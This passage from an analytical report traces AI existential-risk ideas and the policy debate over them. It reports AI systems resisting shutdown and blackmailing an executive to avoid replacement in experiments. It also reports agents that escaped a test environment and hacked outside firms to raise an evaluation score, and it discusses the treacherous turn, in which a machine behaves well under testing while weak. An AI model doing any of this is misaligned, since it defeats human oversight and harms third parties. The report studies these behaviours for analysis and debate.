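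The philosophical part of the orthogonality thesis goes back to David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a machine could know every moral truth and still have no desire to act on it. Bostrom found support in Hume but didn't want to depend on him, so he defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but such a man could still be excellent at planning. Someone who believes that any fully rational being would be moral can therefore still accept the thesis, as long as a machine can be very good at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

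Bostrom admitted some exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, later defended a narrower version of the thesis. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary, stresses that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on what a superintelligence "could be" programmed to want. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that a dangerous one is likely. To argue that, Bostrom needed the further claim that it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human values. This claim made sense when people expected programmers to write the goals by hand, but it is less obvious today because companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

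Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. Its main author, Omohundro, used von Neumann's theory to derive four "drives" in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007): efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist being turned off even if nobody had programmed it to value survival, because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro had contacts among the rationalists, and in his talk he credited Carl Shulman with some additions to the argument.

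Bostrom's list has five items: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive", noting that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so helps them with most of their other aims. He also argued that even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep checking its count and acquire more resources for more checks, if doing so didn't interfere with its goals. He thought powerful rivals might change these conclusions in ways nobody yet understood.

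Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, illustrates the same problem with a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off. He and his colleagues also found a possible answer within expected-utility theory. Suppose a robot's goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Its plan is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10 to the owner. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 5. If it lets the owner decide, and she knows which case is real, she will switch it off in the bad case. The expected value is then half of 20, or 10, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. This works only while the robot remains uncertain and the owner judges well, but it shows that a maximiser doesn't always have a reason to resist being switched off.

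### Who thought of the paperclips?

The paperclip maximiser is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, because the machine is extremely good at pursuing an absurd goal and people are an obstacle to it.

The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer is Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians' mailing list on 11 March 2003, about a "pure computational intelligence" devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his 2003 paper at a conference in Germany that summer, and he must have written it earlier. The paper contains the first full description, and it cites Yudkowsky on other subjects but not on this. An early version of the LessWrong wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* credited Bostrom.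 The current version, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)*, credits Yudkowsky, who in 2023 offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his. Either man may have thought of the example first, or they may have discussed it, but in any case it came from transhumanist circles.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the paperclip maximizer. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky now says he meant that programmers might choose a good goal but the machine might end up with a different one. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happened to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Researchers call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment. Better instructions might solve the first problem but wouldn't solve the second.

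### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for the first superintelligence. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act only where those wishes agreed. Bostrom had similarly suggested in 2003 that we could ask a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think.

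Philosophers had been appealing to what people would want if they knew more for over a century before Yudkowsky proposed "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". Sidgwick, for example, considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they could foresee all the consequences. Yudkowsky applied this idea to humanity as a whole and proposed that an AI work out the answer. The transhumanist element is the condition that people think much faster and know far more, which would make them enhanced people. Someone who trusts their present values more than those of an enhanced self has less reason to want the AI to rely on what that self would want.

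The proposal resembles utilitarianism in giving everyone a say and combining the results, but it doesn't add up gains and losses. Suppose a change would make two people better off by 3 each and a third worse off by 5. The total is a gain of 1, so someone adding up utilities would make the change. Yudkowsky's machine would probably do nothing, because he wanted it to be easier for people to block an action than to approve one, though he didn't require everyone to agree. The proposal is also based only on the wishes of people who already exist. Animals and future generations count only if those people would care about them, whereas a total utilitarian would count them directly.

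Utilitarian ideas enter AI safety more directly when researchers try to design a machine to serve many people at once. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell discusses a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If every person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so giving everyone's preferences equal weight is a moral choice, and somebody still has to decide what counts as one unit of preference for each person. Like Harsanyi, Russell thinks a machine should ignore any preference for other people's suffering.

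### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas in one argument. An intelligence explosion could give the first superintelligence a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take complete control. The orthogonality thesis means we can't assume that its goals will be good. Because of instrumental convergence, even a machine with a trivial goal would have reasons to take resources that people need and to remove anyone who might stop it. He concluded that an existential catastrophe is likely unless the machine's makers first solve the hard problem of controlling it. Bostrom later discusses possible goals for such a machine, including coherent extrapolated volition.

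Bostrom warned in his 2012 paper that a machine which cooperates because cooperation serves its goal would turn on people once killing them served that goal better. In the book, he later called this the treacherous turn. It limits what engineers can learn by testing the machine first. While a machine is weak, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, since people would change it or switch it off if it behaved badly. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good goals, though still some evidence, because a badly designed machine may also be bad at hiding its flaws.

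The book turned a scattered literature into an academic argument that people could study without reading old mailing lists. But some parts of the argument can be true without the others. If AI improves slowly and many companies have systems of similar ability, one system might not gain a decisive advantage over the rest, but any of them could still have bad goals. Someone can also accept the orthogonality thesis and think an intelligence explosion is very unlikely.

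### What published safety research is about

*Superintelligence* was influential, but most research on making AI safe does not start from it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work. They searched two academic databases for papers about AI or machine learning with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading and filtering.

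Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for instance a program that classifies images badly when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. Other groups deal with monitoring, attacks that feed a system misleading data, and robots or programs that do something dangerous while learning by trial and error. The smallest group is about "undesirable behavior", such as systems that tamper with their own rewards. Only "some papers" in the sample discuss existential risk directly, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh place them in this group. They don't count these papers separately, so the review supports "a small minority" but not a precise percentage.

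The search terms partly explain the result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the sample can include a paper about classifying noisy data even if its author never thought of it as AI safety. The review also left out posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people influenced by the movements publish a lot of their work, and it included few papers that had not been peer reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. Their review is good evidence against the claim that AI safety is only about existential risk, but it can't show how much of the work inside the largest AI companies is about that risk.

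Some of the movements' concepts also appear outside the smallest group. Under "lack of control enforcement", the review includes research on machines whose goals differ from human preferences, and on learning systems that develop a second optimiser with its own goals. Yudkowsky's institute helped to develop both subjects. A researcher can work on either without holding any view about extinction, for example because a faulty product would be expensive.

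Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who co-wrote the review, has also questioned what an existential catastrophe from AI would look like. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2024), she calls the usual picture "decisive" risk: a powerful system gets out of control, and an abrupt event kills everyone or ruins civilisation for good. She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society over time. AI might spread manipulation, make computer systems easier to attack, extend surveillance and disrupt the economy. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, until society collapses irreversibly after a shock it could once have survived.

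An accumulative catastrophe still fits Bostrom's definition, which requires permanence but not speed. It could happen without an intelligence explosion or a machine with strange goals, so arguments against those ideas don't apply to it. If such catastrophes are included, work on surveillance or election fraud might also count as preventing existential risk. However, people have more time to correct gradual harms, and societies have recovered from very bad combinations of war, plague and economic collapse. Supporting Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires some reason to think that they wouldn't recover this time.

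### Do the old concepts fit language models?

Companies train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. They don't write down a utility function for it, and nobody knows in advance exactly what it will end up pursuing. Researchers still use the older concepts, but they now often treat them as hypotheses to test.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices fitted a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function more closely. Some of these functions gave different values to the lives of people from different countries, so the models were becoming more consistent without becoming more utilitarian. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues found behaviour less like that of a utility maximiser. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated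 the mistakes that recurred from those that varied between attempts. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of mistakes that varied. Such a system may cause an accident but is less likely to carry out a long plan against its owners.

Instrumental convergence is the concept that matters most for current arguments about dangerous agents, and Thorstad thinks its defenders conflate three claims. The first, which he doesn't dispute, is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents will in fact seek power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Only the third claim supports the conclusion that AI is an existential risk.

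*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) contains the best-known attempt to prove something like instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three other states. If we shuffle the values of these four states in every possible way, shutdown is the most valuable in only a quarter of the arrangements, so a patient agent would usually avoid it.

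Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is a long way from conquering humanity. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states, the same counting puts the best state there in 97 per cent of arrangements. This would imply that we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is implausible because a clever agent would see that the states are much alike. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could harm her in several ways, such as robbery, blackmail or murder, but could help her across in only one. That doesn't make him likely to harm her, because his values come from his upbringing and character, not from a random shuffle. AI systems don't get their goals at random either.

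This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast. A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that one sufficiently powerful system seeking control might be enough to create the danger if nothing else could stop it, even if most possible agents, and most real ones, don't seek control. Training isn't random, but it may push systems toward seeking control, since companies reward them for finishing long and difficult tasks, and a system that lets obstacles stop it will finish fewer of them.

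Some experiments support part of this reply. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97 per cent of runs in certain versions of the test. Two researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared in their tests when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority, which suggests that ambiguous instructions caused it more than any drive to survive. But Palisade found that some models interfered even when told not to.

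The same year, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by giving them access to a fictional firm's email. When a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often threatened to expose him. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and blackmailing one man is much less serious than disempowering humanity. But Thorstad's comparison with a person who wouldn't rob a bank assumes that a system's other values will restrain it, and in this test they usually didn't.

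## How did the idea reach the public and governments, and did it crowd out other harms?

Before 2015, most of the people who worried about superintelligence were talking to one another. In January of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the non-profit the year before. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and thousands of researchers signed the letter. They called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", hoped that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and mentioned dangers only as "pitfalls", so even a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could readily sign.

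### From pitfalls to extinction

The debate intensified after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the institute published a second letter, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024), but no major laboratory stopped.

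That May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers said that experts found it hard to voice such concerns, and that they wanted to show these experts how many others shared them.

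Politicians took up the sentence within months. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in September. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, quoted it to the UN General Assembly the same month and called it an "expert consensus", although many experts disagreed with it. In November the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union together at Bletchley Park, where they agreed on a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Days earlier, more than a hundred civil society groups had complained to the prime minister that companies dominated the event and that he was neglecting the harm AI was already doing.

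Donors also paid for advisers. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon replied that it did not run the fellowships to pursue a policy agenda. The arrangement wasn't unusual, since scientific societies and other outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades. But Bristow and colleagues list it among the complaints of researchers who study present harms. These researchers say the people focused on existential risk are better at getting sympathetic people into influential posts. Both the complaint and the denial are hard to check, because an adviser can shape a bill without anyone outside the office knowing.

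### What the signatories put their names to

The table compares eight public texts, three of which this report has not discussed before. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked companies to let staff raise concerns without punishment. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international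 effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The table covers only the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which states its central claim.

| Text | Extinction | Future generations, or humanity's lost potential | Value added up across lives | Great benefits from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nearly ("replace us") | No | No | Yes |
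| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, June 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Call for a ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | Yes, in the preamble | No | No | Yes, from narrower tools |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
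| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |

The public heard about extinction, but mostly not about the rest of Bostrom's definition. None of these texts adds up future lives or treats a comfortable future without posthumans as a disaster. The 2023 statement compares AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which people fear for themselves and their children. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that Ord's definition also covers permanent collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, but proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction because that is what most people in the AI debate are talking about.

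Six of the eight texts mention great benefits from AI. This need not reflect transhumanism, since a government that hopes for better medicine or a company with something to sell has ordinary reasons to expect benefits, and none of the texts promises a posthuman civilisation. "Pacing the Frontier" refers to AI's potential, not humanity's. Soares objected to its phrase "To realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He also criticised the letter's first sentence, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He compared it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will probably collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes.

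A claim's absence from a joint letter doesn't show that the signatories reject it, because each added claim reduces the number of people willing to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks "Pacing the Frontier" was right not to spell out the full threat, since people could then sign without accepting any particular view of it. Some signatories added personal statements closer to the old transhumanist hopes. One OpenAI employee wrote of eliminating death and disease, and of a "Multipolar galaxy" that people would share with many superintelligences. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote only that AI is progressing very fast, that companies have reasons to hurry despite the risks, and that a change of pace would need preparation.

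Kessler (2024) argues in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* that longtermist narratives have shaped how people popularise AI risk, and gives the 2023 statement as an example. But the statement doesn't mention future people or any duty to benefit them. The claim is stronger if it refers to people and funding, because the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, had grants from Open Philanthropy. Those grants don't show that the statement itself is longtermist.

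Kessler also cites *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN secretary-general, as a sign of longtermist influence on governments. The report does give future generations a prominent place. But the founders of the United Nations wrote in 1945 that they wanted to save "succeeding generations" from war, so diplomats had such language long before longtermism.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below Bostrom's for existential risk, and on his scale such an incident would be a local disaster. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, discusses loss of control alongside fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and notes that experts disagree about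 how likely loss of control is.

The vocabulary of AI safety has spread further than the moral theory. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI warn of a "catastrophe" if companies build highly capable systems before solving "problems of alignment and safety". They ask the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing their work. They use "alignment", a specialist's word a decade earlier, without explaining it.

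### Does fear of extinction distract people?

Almost as soon as warnings of extinction became prominent, critics complained that they distracted from present harms. TIME reported that some of the criticism of the pause letter came from progressives in the AI community who thought talk of an apocalyptic future drew attention away from what companies were already doing. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, mentions a *Washington Post* article from a week later that called the danger "purely hypothetical". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered such critics by saying that societies can manage more than one risk at a time.

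In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the complaint. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

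Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
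| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about three or four would look true by chance.

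If the headlines distracted people, ratings for immediate harms should fall. Two of the three pairs of results for immediate harms show no sign of a fall, and the February experiment found a small rise. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in June. The June results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The paper's title claims slightly more than the results support, since "no consistent evidence of distraction" isn't quite the same as "no distraction", but any effect on opinion seems to be small.

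Hoes can't have been trying to help the people who fear extinction, since she announced the study's results with the phrase "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that welcomes the study, criticizes her for using that phrase. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public discussion should not be "either-or".

The critics were often worried about how institutions divide limited time and money, which the experiments didn't measure. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings and gives six to superintelligence, it has four left for everything else, even if its members care about bias as much as before. Reading five headlines in a paid online survey also differs from seeing three years of news coverage, and the participants weren't the officials and foundation staff who decide what to fund.

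People who want the public to act on AI have found the extinction message fairly weak. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the risk relates to their own lives. In message tests with 1,063 people, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign groups and studied which messages persuade people, not which are true. Still, if the extinction message struggles to hold the public's attention, it is unlikely to have crowded out other harms entirely.

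### Laws, budgets and attention

Swoboda and colleagues try to reconstruct the argument that the critics would need. In this argument, talking about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, gives more influence to technology executives who want to regulate themselves, and leads companies to steer discussion, and politicians to steer legislation, towards the future. If these effects occur, the argument goes, the talk distracts from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They judge the argument "largely unsupported". One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their reasons deserve checking.

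Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, and they say ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of existential risk. That is surely right for most investors, but it leaves out companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders wanted to build the technology before someone less careful did. Talk of existential risk did increase investment in that way, whether or not it also led anyone to neglect bias.

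Their case about company messaging is also mixed. They mention that Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, which shows that a company can't ignore a harm that embarrasses it. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that restrictive contracts stopped staff from warning regulators, and infer that the company preferred silence about all risks. But a company can stop its employees from speaking about risks while its executives discuss the distant future on television.

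The evidence on legislation is stronger, and in California it suggests that work on catastrophic risks did not stop lawmakers from addressing other harms. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It would have made developers of the largest models guard against disasters such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites critics who say that such proposals pull the American debate towards speculative threats. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Around the same time, he signed several bills about deepfakes. A year later he signed the frontier AI law with the 50-person threshold and, within two weeks, another law that requires makers of companion chatbots to have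 a plan for users who talk about suicide.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered both kinds of harm. It made developers report safety tests of very large models and told agencies to deal with discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. President Trump revoked the order, including both parts, on his first day back in office. The two causes had the same opponents here, whereas if they were rivals for political attention, the loss of one should have helped the other.

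Britain is a better example for the critics. In September 2023 the government disbanded its independent advisory board on data and AI ethics without announcing it. The same year it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written about "God-like AI", and the taskforce hired from organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. This doesn't prove that ministers moved money or attention from one body to the other. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This explicitly excluded a present harm, but ministers justified it by citing crime and national security, which are also present concerns.

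*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the view of members of the House of Lords that apocalyptic fears about AI are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords thought catastrophic risks less likely but not impossible. The article adds that AI can harm people in poorer countries in ways that neither the debate about extinction nor rich countries' lists of immediate harms cover.

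Whether funding for AI safety takes money from work on AI's present harms depends on who gives it. An effective altruist foundation that stopped funding AI safety would probably spend more on pandemics, malaria or farm animals, not on research into biased hiring software. Universities filling posts and governments setting research budgets are more likely to choose directly between the two. Swoboda and colleagues report that established AI ethics organisations kept their funding and that public interest in the subject held steady or grew, but they admit there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased or abusive material from training data may reduce discrimination but do little to stop a powerful system from escaping control, so a laboratory with one free team has to choose. Nobody seems to have measured how often such trade-offs occur.

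### Who benefits from the warning?

Some critics say the warnings are dishonest as well as distracting. One version of this argument draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker in an honest discussion claims that a statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by norms the listeners share. Critics who apply these three tests say that warnings of extinction fail them all. They argue that the idea of a superintelligent machine is confused, because intelligence belongs to a living person in a society. They also say that the executives who give the warnings profit when their products seem powerful, and that the rules these executives propose come from rich countries, though the whole world has to live with the results.

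The claim about intelligence is the weakest. A system that can break into computers or run a laboratory can do damage even if machines never understand anything as people do. The point about norms is fair and is a reason to include more countries in the decision, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

Some evidence supports the charge of insincerity. In 2023 OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly asking for regulation. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports a New York State Assembly member's claim that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. But the charge applies only to people with something to sell. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and many who signed the 2023 statement were academics. Even a company that exaggerates its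 power for profit may, by accident, be right about the danger.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a lot of speculation about what machines might become, but little about who owns them, what infrastructure they need or how much power large companies have. This is a useful criticism of that literature, since a machine would need data centres to take over the world, and people decide whether to build them. The review is only limited evidence that existential risk drew attention away from other harms, because it selected papers mainly about existential risk and so can't show whether other researchers wrote less about surveillance or labour as a result.

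### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues reject the usual picture of the dispute, in which one camp, often called "AI ethics", cares about discrimination, exploited workers and concentrated power, and the other, called "AI safety" or "alignment", cares about machines that escape control. Bristow and colleagues point out that the labels mislead. Bias is called a "short-term" problem but will not go away soon, while loss of control is called "long-term" but could come within a decade. The label "safety" also fits the first camp's concerns, since faulty software that leads to wrongful arrests puts people's safety at risk.

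They think the main factual disagreement is about how likely anyone is to build an uncontrollable agent. Someone who thinks this is nearly impossible will see any time spent on the risk as wasted, whatever their moral theory.

They also find that alignment research tends to express utilitarian aims, such as protecting the largest number of people, including future generations. Research on present harms is more often egalitarian or prioritarian, with prioritarians giving extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Suppose a regulator can prevent either a small loss to ten million comfortable people or a severe loss to ten thousand poor people, and the total loss is the same. A utilitarian would be indifferent, while a prioritarian would help the poor. Utilitarian values therefore did carry over into the choice of what to work on, even though they are missing from the public letters.

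But the two sides agree on a lot. According to Bristow and colleagues, both distrust companies that regulate themselves, support impact assessments, and worry that mistakes built into systems now will be hard to reverse. Both sides also blame competition. Some people raise both concerns in the same text. In one sentence of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the employees list entrenched inequality, misinformation and loss of control that could lead to human extinction. They also quote a joint statement by the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, which begins with algorithmic bias, disinformation and lost jobs.

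Researchers on present harms and researchers on alignment want many of the same laws, but they often argue in public. Bristow and colleagues report complaints from both groups that help to explain why. Researchers on present harms say that others dismissed their work as a pet issue, and that some of them lost their jobs for raising it at companies that later invested in safety. Alignment researchers say their critics call them a cult instead of answering their arguments.

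### "Doomers" and "effective altruists"

By 2025 the loudest opponents of the idea were in the US government. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In August, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no single company's system had suddenly pulled ahead of the others. In October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it.

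"Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. It covers both people who want a worldwide ban on AI and people who run companies that build it, though the two groups disagree about nearly everything a government would have to decide. Sacks did have an argument about the evidence, since a sudden leap in ability by one machine was central to Bostrom's 2014 book. But most of the other ways AI might do great harm don't require such a leap.

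"Effective altruist" also became an insult. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Anthropic's founders did have ties to the movement, but Hegseth used a label meant for people who worry about the far future to attack limits on present harms. Civil liberties groups had opposed such surveillance and weapons long before effective altruism existed.

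The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation, makes a more considered case that discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically" but grew because billionaires such as Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried paid for it. It also argues that transhumanism and total utilitarianism don't reflect what most people believe. The money certainly mattered, but the public texts leave out the unpopular philosophy, so a voter who rejects that philosophy can still agree with nearly everything in them.

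Some critics have linked the idea of existential risk from AI to people who attack it. Bareis and colleagues write that Vice President Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to US policy. This is hard to believe of Andreessen, whose manifesto attacked the idea, or of Vance, given his speech in Paris.

Events in 2026 made the labels harder to apply. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, by Axios (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that the world might have to pace AI development. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, signed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's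 chief executive and Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan before he joined OpenAI, among others. Both companies endorsed it. In September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier".

The list of names doesn't show that the concern has become independent of the movements. By one count that thezvi reproduces, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first evening, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic is the company with the closest ties to effective altruism, but more than half of the signatures came from other companies. Opponents dismissed the letter as a bid for profit, a delusion or a step towards international tyranny, although the signatories had asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown.

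## Do these movements form a single ideology?

Some academic critics, like politicians who mock "doomers", group people who want to ban superintelligence with people who are building it. The critics defend this grouping by arguing that transhumanism, utilitarianism and effective altruism have grown into one worldview, and that the people who disagree about AI mostly want the same future.

### The techno-utopian approach

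*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes this argument from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer then worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They consider the study of catastrophes vital but think its founders tied it to a "techno-utopian approach" made up of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

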